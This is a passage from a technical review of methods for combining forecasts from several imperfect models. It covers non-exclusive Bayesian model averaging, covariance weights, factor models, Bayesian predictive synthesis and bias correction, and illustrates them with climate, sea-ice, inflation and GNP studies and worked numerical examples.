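p(y | D) = p(y | M_1, D) P(M_1 | D) + p(y | M_2, D) P(M_2 | D) − p(y | M_1 and M_2, D) P(M_1 and M_2 | D).

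With three models, the analyst applies the inclusion–exclusion principle by subtracting the overlap between each pair and adding back the overlap among all three. With more models, the analyst keeps alternating between subtracting and adding as the groups get larger.

Suppose near-copies A and B each have a 50% probability of being adequate and a 40% probability of being adequate together. Model C has a 40% probability of being adequate and is never adequate when A or B is. The probability that at least one model is adequate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1. If A and B imply 3 °C of warming and C implies 5 °C, the corrected formula gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.8 °C. Ordinary BMA would rescale the three probabilities to add up to one, lowering C's weight from 40% to 29% and the average to 3.57 °C.

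With 31 models there are about 2.1 billion combinations, too many to calculate one by one, so Olson and colleagues sample instead. In each draw, they propose a value for the quantity they want to forecast, values for the other unknowns, and tolerances. They then check which models are adequate under that draw and keep it only if at least one is. The forecast is the distribution of the values proposed for the forecast quantity in the remaining draws. A draw counts once whether one model is adequate or ten, so a cluster of similar models gets no extra weight for its size. The share of draws in which two models are both adequate gives their joint probability.

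They applied this to the amount of global warming at which the Arctic would lose nearly all its September ice, defined as an extent below 1 million square kilometres. A model was adequate if it matched, within the tolerances, the observed average ice extent, the observed sensitivity of the ice to warming, and the unknown true warming at which the ice would disappear. Fixed tolerances had produced flat distributions with sharp edges, so the final version treats the tolerances as uncertain too. They ran the analysis five times, with different observations and different assumptions about how much of the recent ice loss was natural.

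| Ice observations | Share of ice loss assumed natural | Mean warming for an ice-free September | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadISST | 0% | 2.21 K | 1.44 to 3.17 K |
| HadISST | 40% | 3.12 K | 1.73 to 4.59 K |
| NSIDC | 20% | 2.11 K | 1.35 to 2.92 K |
| NSIDC | 40% | 2.35 K | 1.32 to 4.05 K |
| NSIDC, average extent only | – | 2.90 K | 1.60 to 4.43 K |
| Average of the five | – | 2.54 K | 1.49 to 3.83 K |

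The last interval averages the endpoints of the other five, so it leaves out some of the disagreement between them.

The overlaps mattered most when average ice extent was the only constraint. The probability that more than one model was adequate was then about 60%, and ignoring the overlaps made the peak between 2 and 2.5 K too tall and the chance of much higher values too small. When the sensitivity of the ice to warming was added as a second constraint, fewer models were adequate at the same time. In the HadISST version with no natural ice loss, exactly one model was adequate in about 63% of the draws, and correcting for overlaps hardly changed the forecast. The assumption about natural ice loss mattered much more, raising the mean by 0.9 K with the same ice data. Olson and colleagues suggest that ordinary BMA might be good enough when there are many constraints, but they did not test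 this.

### Averaging over combinations of models

Bayesian model combination drops the assumption of one true model in a different way, following Minka's suggestion to treat each combination of models as a hypothesis. In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues trained ten decision trees to classify data. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3 and rescaled the weights to add up to one, which produces 3^10 = 59,049 weightings. They assigned every weighting the same prior probability, computed its posterior probability with Bayes' theorem, and averaged over all the weightings to get the final classifier.

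On 100 examples, BMA gives 17 times as much weight to a tree that gets 95 right as to one that gets 94 right. BMA averaged 81.6% accuracy over 50 data sets, below the 82.4% of a single tree. Bagging, which gives equal votes to trees trained on resampled data, reached 82.8%. Boosting, which concentrates on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, reached 83.6%, and model combination reached 83.9%. Model combination's lead over BMA and the single tree was statistically significant, but its lead over bagging and boosting was not.

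This approach makes better use of several imperfect models, but it does not discount similar ones. Before any data arrive, each tree has an average weight of 10%, so nine near-copies would together have 90%. The data can correct this only gradually.

Olson and colleagues object that the method moves the assumption of exclusivity from single models to combinations of models. If one combination is adequate, a subset of it may be adequate too, yet the method treats the two as mutually exclusive. The objection is convincing if "correct" means adequate within a tolerance. It has less force if each weighting is an exact claim about the probabilities of the outcomes, because two different sets of probabilities can't both be exactly right. Even then, the objection still applies when models are copies. If A and B are identical, giving A 70% and B 30% produces the same forecast as the reverse, and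 a grid of weightings counts that forecast twice.

### Similar models that may be right

All of these discounts assume that similar models are redundant. But two groups working independently could also build similar models because both came close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues raise this objection to their own formula, which might unfairly reduce the weight of such models.

The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it compares S_ij with a fixed distance, σ_S. Suppose two independent models are each only 0.1 from the observations. If their errors are unrelated, the models are about √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 apart. With σ_S = 0.5, each has its weight divided by 1.92 because of the other, almost the same as for an exact duplicate. The effect on the final weights can still be small. If a third independent model is 0.4 from the observations, its weight rises only from 14% to 17%, because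 the formula also discounts it for its similarity to the two better models.

Comparing S_ij² with D_i² + D_j² is a more direct check. The two quantities are about equal when two models' errors are unrelated, however accurate the models are. In the earlier example, both are 0.25 for A and C, so those models' errors are unrelated. For the near-copies A and B, S_ij² is 0.01 and D_i² + D_j² is 0.18. A measure based on correlation would also avoid penalizing models that converge on the truth, but Knutti and colleagues note that it would lose information about the absolute distance. They also found that duplicates in their data were much closer to one another than models typically were to the observations, which makes unfair penalties less likely.

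This check works only where observations exist. For projections of the future, D_i is unknown, so similar projections could result from either convergence or copying. Even a close match with today's climate is ambiguous, since groups often adjust their models to the same observations. In the sea-ice study, none of the five most dependent pairs of models came from the same family. Olson and colleagues give several possible reasons, including shared ideas, shared calibration data and chance.

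### Errors that every model shares

Removing double counting helps with errors shared within a cluster of models. Suppose three of four models are copies with the same error of variance 1, the fourth has an unrelated error of variance 1, and all four also share an error of variance 2. With equal weights, the error variance of the average is 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.63. Giving the three copies half the total weight reduces it to 2 + 0.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The error common to all four models still contributes 2, and no discount based on distances between models can detect it.

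Unlike a weighted average, non-exclusive BMA can go slightly beyond the range of the models, because it allows the truth to lie within a tolerance of an adequate model. But it keeps only the draws in which at least one model is adequate. Olson and colleagues found that in most versions of their analysis, the most likely number of adequate models was one out of 31. They know of no method for calculating how probable it would have been that none of the 31 was adequate if such draws had been kept. An explicit term for the shared discrepancy, which a later section covers, allows for the possibility that every model is wrong in the same direction.

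## Weighting by the joint pattern of errors

Distances between models show which ones resemble each other, but past errors also show whether the models err in the same direction. Covariance-based methods use these past errors and treat the K forecasts as imperfect measurements of the same outcome y, with errors that may be correlated, without trying to identify a true model.

### Forecasts as correlated measurements

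Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, gave this idea a Bayesian form. Let f be the vector of forecasts and 1 a vector of K ones, and suppose that the errors f − y1 follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S. The diagonal of S holds the models' error variances, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. For a forecaster with no other information about y,

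p(y | f) ∝ exp[−½ (f − y1)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − y1)].

The exponent is quadratic in y, so this is a normal distribution. Its mean is a weighted average of the forecasts with weights

w = S⁻¹1 / (1ᵀS⁻¹1),

and its variance is 1/(1ᵀS⁻¹1). The same weights minimise the error variance of the combined forecast among all weights that add up to one. Bates and Granger derived them for two forecasts, and Wang and colleagues credit Newbold and Granger (1974) with the extension to more. If all the covariances are zero, the weights are proportional to 1/s_k², as in Hamill's formula.

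A shared error b that affects every model equally adds t² to every entry of S. This leaves the weights unchanged but raises the forecast variance by t², so the method gives the right uncertainty. For the earlier five models with t² = 2 and s² = 1, the weights are equal and the variance is 2.2. A forecaster who knew that each model's error variance was 3 but treated the errors as independent would also choose equal weights, but would calculate a variance of 3/5 = 0.6, and the 90% intervals would contain only 61% of outcomes.

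The stated variance also affects the centre of the forecast when the forecaster has other information, such as the climate. If the climate has a variance of 4 and the average forecast is 4 degrees above normal, the combined forecast is 2.6 degrees above normal with the correct covariances and 3.5 degrees above normal if the errors are assumed independent. Winkler noted that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

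The derivation assumes unbiased forecasts. Palm and Zellner (1992), in *To combine or not to combine*, analysed a simple model of individual forecasts under several priors and asked whether it makes sense to combine an unbiased forecast with a heavily biased one. Combining them can make sense in the normal model. Suppose two models have unrelated errors of variance 1, and the second also has an unknown bias with a typical size of 2. The second model's total variance is 5, so it gets a weight of 17%, and the combined variance is 0.83, compared with 1 for the first model alone. Once a few outcomes have revealed the bias, subtracting it is better.

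### Negative weights

Now take two models whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.3 and a correlation of 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and the formula gives

w_1 = (1.69 − 1.17) / (1 + 1.69 − 2 × 1.17) = 1.49,

w_2 = −0.49.

The second model gets a negative weight because it tends to exaggerate the first model's error. When the first is 1 degree too warm, the second is on average 1.17 degrees too warm. If the forecasts are 20 and 21 °C, the gap suggests that both are too warm, and the combined forecast is 19.5 °C. In general, the worse model gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 1/1.3 = 0.77.

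These weights reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.92, provided that the correlation really is 0.9. If it is 0.7, they give 1.29.

| Weights | Error variance if the correlation is 0.9 | Error variance if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 1.49 and −0.49, best for 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| 0.90 and 0.10, best for 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The forecaster can gain at most 8% over the better model but could lose 29%. The weights of 1.49 and −0.49 do worse than the better model alone if the true correlation is below 0.86. With 20 independent past occasions, the standard error of a correlation near 0.86 is about 0.06, so an ordinary estimation error can eliminate the gain.

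### Why estimated covariances disappoint

Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in the supporting information to *Model averaging in ecology*, derived how much estimating the weight adds to the error of a two-model combination. If the estimated weight is correct on average and has a standard error of σ_w, the mean squared error of the combination rises by C σ_w², where C is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example, C is 0.35 and 20 occasions give a σ_w of about 0.38, so estimating the weight adds 0.05 to the variance of 0.92 and cancels more than half of the gain. With fewer than about 13 occasions, it cancels all of the gain.

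They also show that constant biases in the same direction enter the formula exactly as a covariance does, which makes it harder for an average to beat the better model. Their analysis assumes that the estimated weight is right on average, which they consider unlikely in practice.

The cost grows with the number of models. For K models with normal errors and n independent occasions, estimating all the covariances multiplies the error variance of the best combination by about

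1 + (K − 1) / (n − K).

With four models, that is an increase of 19% after 20 occasions and of 300% after five.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested the method on four well-known econometric models that forecast the growth of US gross national product (GNP) one to four quarters ahead between 1971 and 1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. One of their extreme cases, with weights estimated from only five quarters, looked like this:

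| | Wharton | Chase | DRI | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth (%) | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Weight | −2.36 | 0.12 | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The combined forecast was a 9.0% fall in GNP, although every model predicted growth. GNP grew by 6.8%, and the simple average of the four forecasts was 6.7%.

With 20 quarters the weights were less extreme but still poor. Over the two measures of GNP and the four horizons, the simple average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower on average than the covariance weights. If equal weights were close to the true optimum, the formula above gives an expected difference of about 16%, so estimation error alone can account for nearly all of the difference. Setting every covariance to zero worked almost as well as the simple average, although the errors were clearly dependent. Forcing the combined forecast to stay within the range of the four individual forecasts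 reduced the mean squared error by only 6.9%.

A less drastic remedy is a prior distribution for S. Clemen and Winkler's prior guess gave all four models the same variance and every pair a correlation of 0.7, which by itself implies equal weights. They averaged the inverse of this guess with the inverse of the estimated matrix, weighting the guess as if it came from a chosen number of quarters of data. For nominal GNP four quarters ahead, the mean squared error was 76.5 without the prior, 60.6 when the prior counted for 4 quarters and 50.8 when it counted for 100, compared with 47.9 for the simple average. In the two-model example above, a similar prior that counts as much as the data changes the weights from 1.49 and −0.49 to 1.05 and −0.05. The error variance is then 0.98 if the correlation is 0.9 and 1.01 if it is 0.7, so the forecaster loses most of the possible gain but avoids almost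 all of the risk.

### Cancelling a shared error

If every model has the same amount of the shared error b, weights that add up to one leave b unchanged. If the amounts differ, the error of model k is a_k b + e_k, where the loading a_k measures how strongly the shared error affects that model. The weighted average then contains b multiplied by w_1 a_1 + … + w_K a_K, and the forecaster can choose weights that make this sum zero.

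With two models whose loadings are 1 and 1.5, the weights must be 3 and −2 to cancel the shared error, since 3 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. These weights multiply the variance of the models' own errors by 3² + 2² = 13. If that variance is 1, full cancellation beats the first model alone only when the shared error has a variance above 12. In the running example, where t² = 2 and s² = 1, the best weights are 1 and 0, which cancel none of the shared error. If the loadings were actually equal, weights of 3 and −2 would leave the whole shared error in place and give a total variance of 15, compared with 3 for the first model alone.

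Cancelling the shared error adds much less variance from the models' own errors when the ensemble is large. Suppose 25 models have a loading of 1 and 25 have a loading of 1.5, all with unrelated own errors. Giving the groups total weights of 3 and −2 removes the shared error and leaves a variance of 13/25 = 0.52, against 2.04 for the average of the first group alone. A mistake in the loadings also does less harm. If the second group's loading were 1.3, the variance would be 0.84. The reduction in variance depends on the own errors being unrelated within each group, which is not the case if a group consists of near-copies.

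### Factor models of forecast errors

Economists estimate the loadings with a factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few common ones. Lee and Seregina (2021), in *Learning from Forecast Errors*, write the vector of K forecast errors at time t as

e_t = B f_t + ε_t.

Here f_t holds one or more common factors (not the forecasts), B holds each model's loadings on them, and ε_t holds the errors specific to each model. With a single factor, f_t is the shared error b.

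The errors are split because K is often too large for the ordinary method. In Lee and Seregina's main application, 120 models have a record of 120 months, so n − K in the formula above is zero. The graphical lasso, a standard solution, estimates the inverse matrix S⁻¹ directly and penalises every non-zero entry outside the diagonal. A zero entry means that two models' errors are unrelated once all the other errors are known, and the method works when most entries are zero. A shared error violates that condition because it links every pair. With t² = 2, s² = 1 and 120 models, the partial correlation between any two models' errors, given all the others, is only about 0.008. A penalty would therefore set all these correlations to zero, and the method would treat the errors as independent. In Lee and Seregina's simulation with 50 forecasts and two factors, the graphical lasso shrank nearly all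 the partial correlations to zero.

Their method removes the common part first:

1. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of errors that account for most of the variance, estimates the factors and the loadings.
2. The graphical lasso estimates the inverse covariance matrix of what remains, the own errors, for which many zero entries are plausible.
3. A matrix identity joins the two parts. With one factor of variance t², loadings a and own-error covariance matrix D, it gives S⁻¹ = D⁻¹ − D⁻¹a aᵀD⁻¹ / (1/t² + aᵀD⁻¹a).
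4. The usual formula turns S⁻¹ into weights.

The estimated weights provably approach the best ones as the data grow, if the errors specific to each model have few links between them. In the simulation, the estimated partial correlations resembled the true ones whether the estimation used one, two or three factors.

For the application, the researchers used 128 monthly US economic series from 1960 to July 2020 and re-estimated everything on a rolling ten-year window. The 120 models differed in their number of lags and of summary factors of the other series. The table gives mean squared errors as a percentage of the error of equal weights.

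| Series | 1 month ahead, no factors | 1 month ahead, with factors | 4 months ahead, no factors | 4 months ahead, with factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 55% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
| S&P 500 share index | 99% | 98% | 83% | 31% |
| Consumer prices | 98% | 85% | 100% | 43% |
| Personal consumption | 89% | 137% | 91% | 3% |
| M1 money stock | 96% | 92% | 273% | 117% |
| Unemployment rate | 34% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
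| Federal funds rate | 298% | 34% | 396% | 16% |

Over horizons of one to four months, the factor version beat equal weights in 24 of 28 comparisons. Three of the four failures were forecasts of the money stock. The benefit usually grew with the horizon.

The largest gains probably have little to do with shared errors. The four-month unemployment measure is the ratio of the future rate to the current one, divided by four, so it is normally about 0.25, yet the equally weighted forecast had a typical error of about 1.5. Some of the 120 models must have made absurd forecasts, and any method that gave them little weight would have looked good. Comparing the graphical lasso with and without factors is more informative, since both versions can discount bad models. The version with factors was more accurate for six of the seven series one month ahead and for all seven at four months.

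In their 2023 follow-up, Lee and Seregina let both the loadings and the links between forecasters' own errors differ between periods, such as before and after a recession, and estimate them from data on both sides of the break. They report that this improved on equal weights for the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The method handles only breaks that have already happened, and the overlapping survey rounds give little evidence about each period.

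### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) combines whole predictive distributions and lets the weights change over time, whereas covariance weights combine point forecasts and treat S as fixed. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (McAlinn and West, 2016) builds on work from the 1980s and 1990s about how a decision maker should learn from expert opinions. The decision maker treats the forecasts as data and works out what they imply about y, given the forecasters' past behavior.

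Let h_k be the predictive distribution of forecaster k and H the set of all K of them. The synthesis formula is

p(y | H) = ∫ α(y | x_1, …, x_K) h_1(x_1) … h_K(x_K) dx_1 … dx_K.

The variables x_k are latent states, which nobody observes. If each forecaster k named a single value x_k with complete certainty, the decision maker would still allow for error in those values. The synthesis function α(y | x_1, …, x_K) is the distribution that the decision maker would then hold for y. Because the forecasters issue distributions instead, the formula averages α over values drawn from those distributions.

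The choice of α determines the method. If α says that y equals x_k with probability w_k, the integral reduces to the weighted sum w_1 h_1(y) + … + w_K h_K(y), so BMA and stacking are special cases. McAlinn and West use a regression:

y = θ_0 + θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_K x_K + noise of variance v.

The coefficients do not have to be positive or add up to one. If forecaster k issues a distribution with mean m_k and variance V_k, the combined mean is θ_0 + Σ θ_k m_k and the combined variance is v + Σ θ_k² V_k. The covariance weights are a limiting case in which the forecasters' errors are normal, the decision maker knows almost nothing else about y, and the states stand for point forecasts.

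The intercept θ_0 can move the forecast outside the range of the models. Suppose two forecasters expect inflation of 3.0% and 3.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and both have recently forecast too high. With θ_0 = −0.4, coefficients of one half and v = 0.09, the combined forecast has a mean of 2.8%, below both forecasts, and a standard deviation of 0.46. McAlinn and West say they leave the coefficients unrestricted to allow for cases in which all forecasters overestimate.

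In the dynamic version, all the coefficients, including the intercept, follow a random walk, so each period's value is the last one plus a small random change. A discount factor sets how fast they can move. At 0.95, the weight of past evidence falls by 5% each period. If the intercept were the only coefficient, it would move 5% of the way towards each new error and would take about 14 periods to absorb half of a sudden shared error. The full model adapts somewhat faster because the other coefficients move too. The intercept therefore suits a shared error that persists for years. A shared error that changes sign unpredictably from one period to the next stays in the forecast and only raises v.

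Fitting alternates between two simulation steps. The first step holds the latent states fixed, which makes the model an ordinary regression with drifting coefficients, and draws those coefficients. The second step draws new states that are plausible both under each forecaster's distribution and given the observed outcome. The program repeats the whole simulation when a new observation arrives.

### Results for US inflation

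McAlinn and West combined four small models of US inflation, which used different lags of inflation, interest rates and unemployment. They tested the forecasts on the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014, using only earlier data for each forecast.

| Method | Mean squared error, 1 quarter ahead | Mean squared error, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.416 |
| BMA | 0.0617 | 0.488 |
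| Equal weights | 0.0575 | 0.428 |
| BPS fitted to 1-quarter forecasts | 0.0512 | 0.400 |
| BPS fitted to 4-quarter forecasts | – | 0.369 |

BPS had 11% less error than equal weights one quarter ahead and 14% less four quarters ahead. Its log score was better by 0.09 per quarter at the short horizon and 0.80 at the long one. BPS has to be fitted to the horizon it forecasts, though. When the version fitted to one-quarter forecasts was extended to four quarters, its log score was 0.86 per quarter worse than that of equal weights, because it badly understated the uncertainty.

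BMA had put nearly all its weight on one of the four models before the test period began. In BPS, a different model had the largest coefficient for most of the test. The intercept stayed fairly close to zero for forecasts one quarter ahead but was further from zero at four quarters, where the models were less reliable. It rose before and during the 2008 financial crisis. The latent states also showed that the models were redundant. Each model was highly predictable from the other three together, but the dependence between pairs was low, so checking one pair at a time would have missed most of the overlap.

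These gains need some caution. McAlinn and West chose the discount factors and priors partly because they forecast well, and they tested on revised data that forecasters did not have at the time. They also do not know how much of the improvement came from the intercept, the drifting weights or the treatment of dependence. Clemen and Winkler's results suggest that an intercept isn't enough by itself, since their regression of GNP on the four forecasts, with an intercept and unrestricted weights, did about as badly as their covariance weights. In BPS, the intercept starts at zero and the coefficients at equal weights, and both change gradually, which limits the damage from estimation error.

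### Later versions

*Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) forecasts several series together. Each series has its own intercept and weights, and a joint covariance matrix links the remaining errors. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) replaces the weights' random walk with regression trees, which split the data by conditions, but keeps a drifting intercept.

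The synthesis formula needs a distribution from every forecaster in every period, but survey respondents often skip rounds. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) adapts the method to missing forecasts, using surveys of inflation forecasts. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) adapts the method to quantiles, for users who care most about bad outcomes.

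*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) returns to mixtures but lets a model's weight depend on the outcome y, so that a forecast can count for more at high outcomes than at low ones. This can shift the centre of a biased forecast, which fixed weights can't do. The paper proves that, as data accumulate, the estimated parameters converge to those of the combination closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if no combination matches it exactly. More data therefore won't remove an error that the chosen weight functions can't express.

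*Bayesian Predictive Synthesis for Dynamic Networks* (2026) gives the clearest result on what an intercept guarantees. It forecasts links between the members of a network, such as which firms will trade with each other, by combining the models' forecasts on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), as in logistic regression. The intercept makes the average forecast probability match the observed frequency. If two models give average probabilities of 10% and 12% for links that form 20% of the time, the fitted combination averages 20%. If no model is true, the synthesis converges to the best combination on the log-odds scale, and the paper gives a formula for its gain in accuracy over BMA.

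Calibration on average is weaker than calibration at every probability level. A combination that is calibrated on average might give a group of links a 5% chance when 15% of them form, if its other forecasts are too high by enough to compensate. The paper notes that a fixed set of models can't guarantee calibration at every level.

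## Estimating and correcting the shared error

Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and three models forecast N(1, 1), N(1.5, 1) and N(2, 1). All three forecasts are too high, so mixing them does not help, and stacking gives all the weight to the first. The table compares the first forecast with two simple corrections.

| Forecast | Distribution | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | N(1, 1) | −1.92 |
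| Stacking, then widening the curve | N(1, 2) | −1.77 |
| Stacking, then removing the bias | N(0, 1) | −1.42 |

A normal curve centred on 1 scores best with a variance of 2, because the outcomes lie at a mean squared distance of 2 from that centre. Widening the curve recovers 0.15 of the 0.50 that the stacked forecast loses, while moving the centre recovers all of it. The order of the steps also matters. If the forecaster subtracts the models' average bias of 1.5 from all three forecasts before stacking, they become N(−0.5, 1), N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), and stacking gives the full weight to N(0, 1), originally the middle model.

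In practice nobody knows the bias. Forecasters can estimate it if they have a record of past outcomes. Otherwise they have to assume how large it might be.

### Estimating a constant bias

If b is constant, the models' average error over n past occasions estimates it, with some noise. Let v be the variance of the noise on each occasion, and let the forecaster's prior for b be normal with mean zero and variance t². If the errors average ē, Bayes' theorem gives

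correction = ē × t² / (t² + v/n),

remaining variance of b = 1 / (1/t² + n/v).

The correction is smaller than the average past error because part of that average is probably due to chance. With a prior variance of 2, a noise variance of 1 and ten past errors averaging 1.5, the forecaster subtracts 1.43 from the next forecast. The remaining variance of the shared error is 0.095, and adding the noise variance gives the corrected forecast a total variance of 1.095. Without the correction, the expected squared error would be about 3.1.

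After a single past error of 1.5, the correction would be only 1.0, with a remaining variance of 0.67. If the noise on neighbouring occasions has a correlation of 0.5, ten errors contain about as much information as four independent ones, and the correction falls to 1.33 with a remaining variance of 0.23.

The weather method estimates a separate bias or regression line for each of the K members, while correcting the combined forecast requires only one bias or regression line in total.

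### Correcting with the latest error

Many shared errors are neither constant nor random. They persist for a while and then fade. Let ρ be the correlation between successive errors of the combined forecast, and suppose the forecaster subtracts a fraction γ of the last error from the next forecast. The mean squared error is then multiplied by

1 + γ² − 2γρ.

Subtracting a fraction γ of the last error reduces the mean squared error when γ is positive and below 2ρ, and the reduction is largest at γ = ρ. Subtracting half of the last error therefore helps whenever ρ is above 0.25.

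Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, tried this on the airline data of Bates and Granger. The better of the two original forecasts had a mean squared error of 188, and their average had 150. Subtracting half of the previous month's error reduced it to 103, a larger improvement than combining gave. The errors of the average had a month-to-month correlation of 0.54, and the formula predicts a mean squared error of 106 at that correlation.

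The correction did not help in every month. The average forecast was too low by 21 in March 1953 and by 20 in April, and the correction reduced April's error to 9.5. In May the average forecast was only 3 too high, but the correction, still adjusting for April's error, made it 13 too high.

Liu and Vasnev then corrected the average next-quarter forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' quarterly forecasts since the late 1960s. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the corrected average, using a fraction of 0.5, divided by that of the uncorrected average, so values below 1 are improvements. It leaves out 2020 to 2022.

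| Series | Using the current quarter's error | Using the survey's own estimate of that error | Using the latest error already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

A fraction near 0.5 worked well in the first column for every series except consumer prices, where the best fraction was about 0.3 and the gain was 3%. The formula gives 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so the three large gains are about as expected.

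But forecasters can't use the error in the first column, because official figures for the current quarter do not exist yet when they forecast the next one. The middle column uses the survey's own estimate for the current quarter instead, and only the unemployment forecasts still improve. The last column uses the last quarter with published data, and the forecasts for all four series get worse. Correcting for a smaller fraction of the error did less harm but brought almost no improvement. The method therefore suits forecasts whose outcomes become known before the next forecast is due, as the airline totals did.

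The correction also helps less at longer forecast horizons. At four quarters ahead, the best fraction reduced the typical error by 1% to 3%. In the COVID period, the correction did harm because it carried very large errors forward into quarters with quite different conditions. With 2020 to 2022 included, it made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse.

Liu and Vasnev compared correcting with weighting in a smaller test. They evaluated six regular forecasters of unemployment from 2006 to 2019, treating the last error as known.

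| Method | Mean squared error relative to the plain average |
|---|---|
| Weights estimated from past errors | 1.03 |
| Each forecaster corrected, then averaged | 1.21 |
| Estimated weights, then half of the last error corrected | 0.59 |
| Plain average, then half of the last error corrected | 0.51 |

Here the choice of weights mattered far less than the correction. Liu and Vasnev also prove that, with a perfect correction, any two sets of weights that draw on the same information give the same final forecast. The correction requires only the errors of the combined forecast.

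Economists have an older method, intercept correction, which adds the full last error to the next forecast on the assumption that the average level has shifted. By the formula, this helps only if ρ is above 0.5. In the survey data, it improved forecasts of the first three series by 1% to 3% but made forecasts of consumer prices 23% worse. The time-varying intercept in Bayesian predictive synthesis makes a similar correction more gradually.

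### Recalibrating the combined distribution

The corrections so far move the centre of a forecast, whereas recalibration adjusts all its probabilities. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the combined forecast, so that F(y) is the probability it gave to values up to the outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, F(y) is below 0.1 in a tenth of cases, below 0.5 in half, and so on. To correct departures from this pattern, let G(u) be the share of past cases in which F(y) was at most u. The recalibrated probability of values up to x is then G(F(x)).

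In the opening example, the stacked forecast has median 1, but 84% of outcomes fall below 1, so G(0.5) = 0.84. The recalibrated forecast puts 84% of its probability below 1, which is correct for outcomes drawn from N(0, 1). With enough data to estimate the whole curve G, recalibration turns N(1, 1) into exactly N(0, 1).

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated. Such an average is underconfident. For the curve, they used the cumulative beta distribution, which has only two parameters, α and β. With α = β = 2, the curve moves probabilities away from the middle, from 20% to about 10% and from 80% to about 90%.

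The same curve can correct a shared bias, even when the corrected probability falls outside the range of the models' probabilities. Suppose frost occurred on 30% of the past nights for which the models' average probability was 10%. With β = 1, the curve raises the probability to the power α, and α = 0.52 turns 10% into 30%. It also turns 5% into 21% and 15% into 37%, whether or not the record contains many such nights. Where such nights are rare, the correction depends heavily on the assumed form of the two-parameter curve.

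Recalibration applies the same curve on every occasion, so it can remove a constant bias and give the distribution the right average width. But if the models are too warm on some days and too cold on others, the curve can only spread the probability more widely. Learning about extreme outcomes also takes many cases. If 5% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 1% point, the forecaster should expect to see about five of them in 100 occasions, give or take two.

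### A "none of these" component

Forecasters can also prepare for days when all the models fail. Classical BMA can weight only the models it is given, so a forecaster can add a deliberately vague one to the mixture, such as the long-run climate or a very wide normal curve.

Suppose the combined forecast is N(20, 1) and the forecaster gives 5% of the weight to N(20, 100), which has a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

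| Outcome | Log score without the wide component | Log score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| 25 °C | −13.42 | −6.34 |

Adding the wide component worsens the log score by at most about 0.05 per case, because the original forecast keeps 95% of its weight. One outcome of 25 °C improves the score by 7.1, enough to offset the loss over about 140 ordinary cases. If such misses occur less than once in about 140 cases, a 5% weight is too large.

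The EM algorithm from the weather method can estimate the wide component's weight from past cases, since the component is another member. The component's responsibility is 0.5% when the outcome is 20 °C and 99.9% when it is 25 °C, so the days with high responsibility are those when every model failed.

The weight has to be a mixture weight. If the forecaster instead used Bayes' theorem to decide which single model produced all the data, the wide component would lose about 1.8 in log odds on every ordinary day and have almost no weight after ten such days.

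A wide component improves the tails of the forecast without moving its centre. In the opening example, where the bias is present in every case, shifting the forecast would do much better. A wide component is most useful against occasional large errors in unpredictable directions.

### A separate term for what the models miss

Climate projections for 2080 have no record of outcomes, and the present climate provides only one comparison between models and reality. When outcomes are this scarce, the forecaster can add a shared discrepancy, a term for the gap between reality and what the models agree on, and give it a prior distribution.

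Statisticians proposed this for climate models in two papers published in 2013. Both papers begin with a consensus m, the average that an unlimited number of models of the same kind would approach, and treat each model as

f_k = m + e_k.

They differ in how they connect m to reality. In Chandler (2013), *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness*, the models scatter around a consensus that itself deviates from reality:

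m = y + b.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, start from the consensus and describe reality as a departure from it:

y = m + d.

The discrepancy d is b with the opposite sign. In Chandler's version, d is independent of the real climate, whereas in Rougier and colleagues' version it is independent of the consensus.

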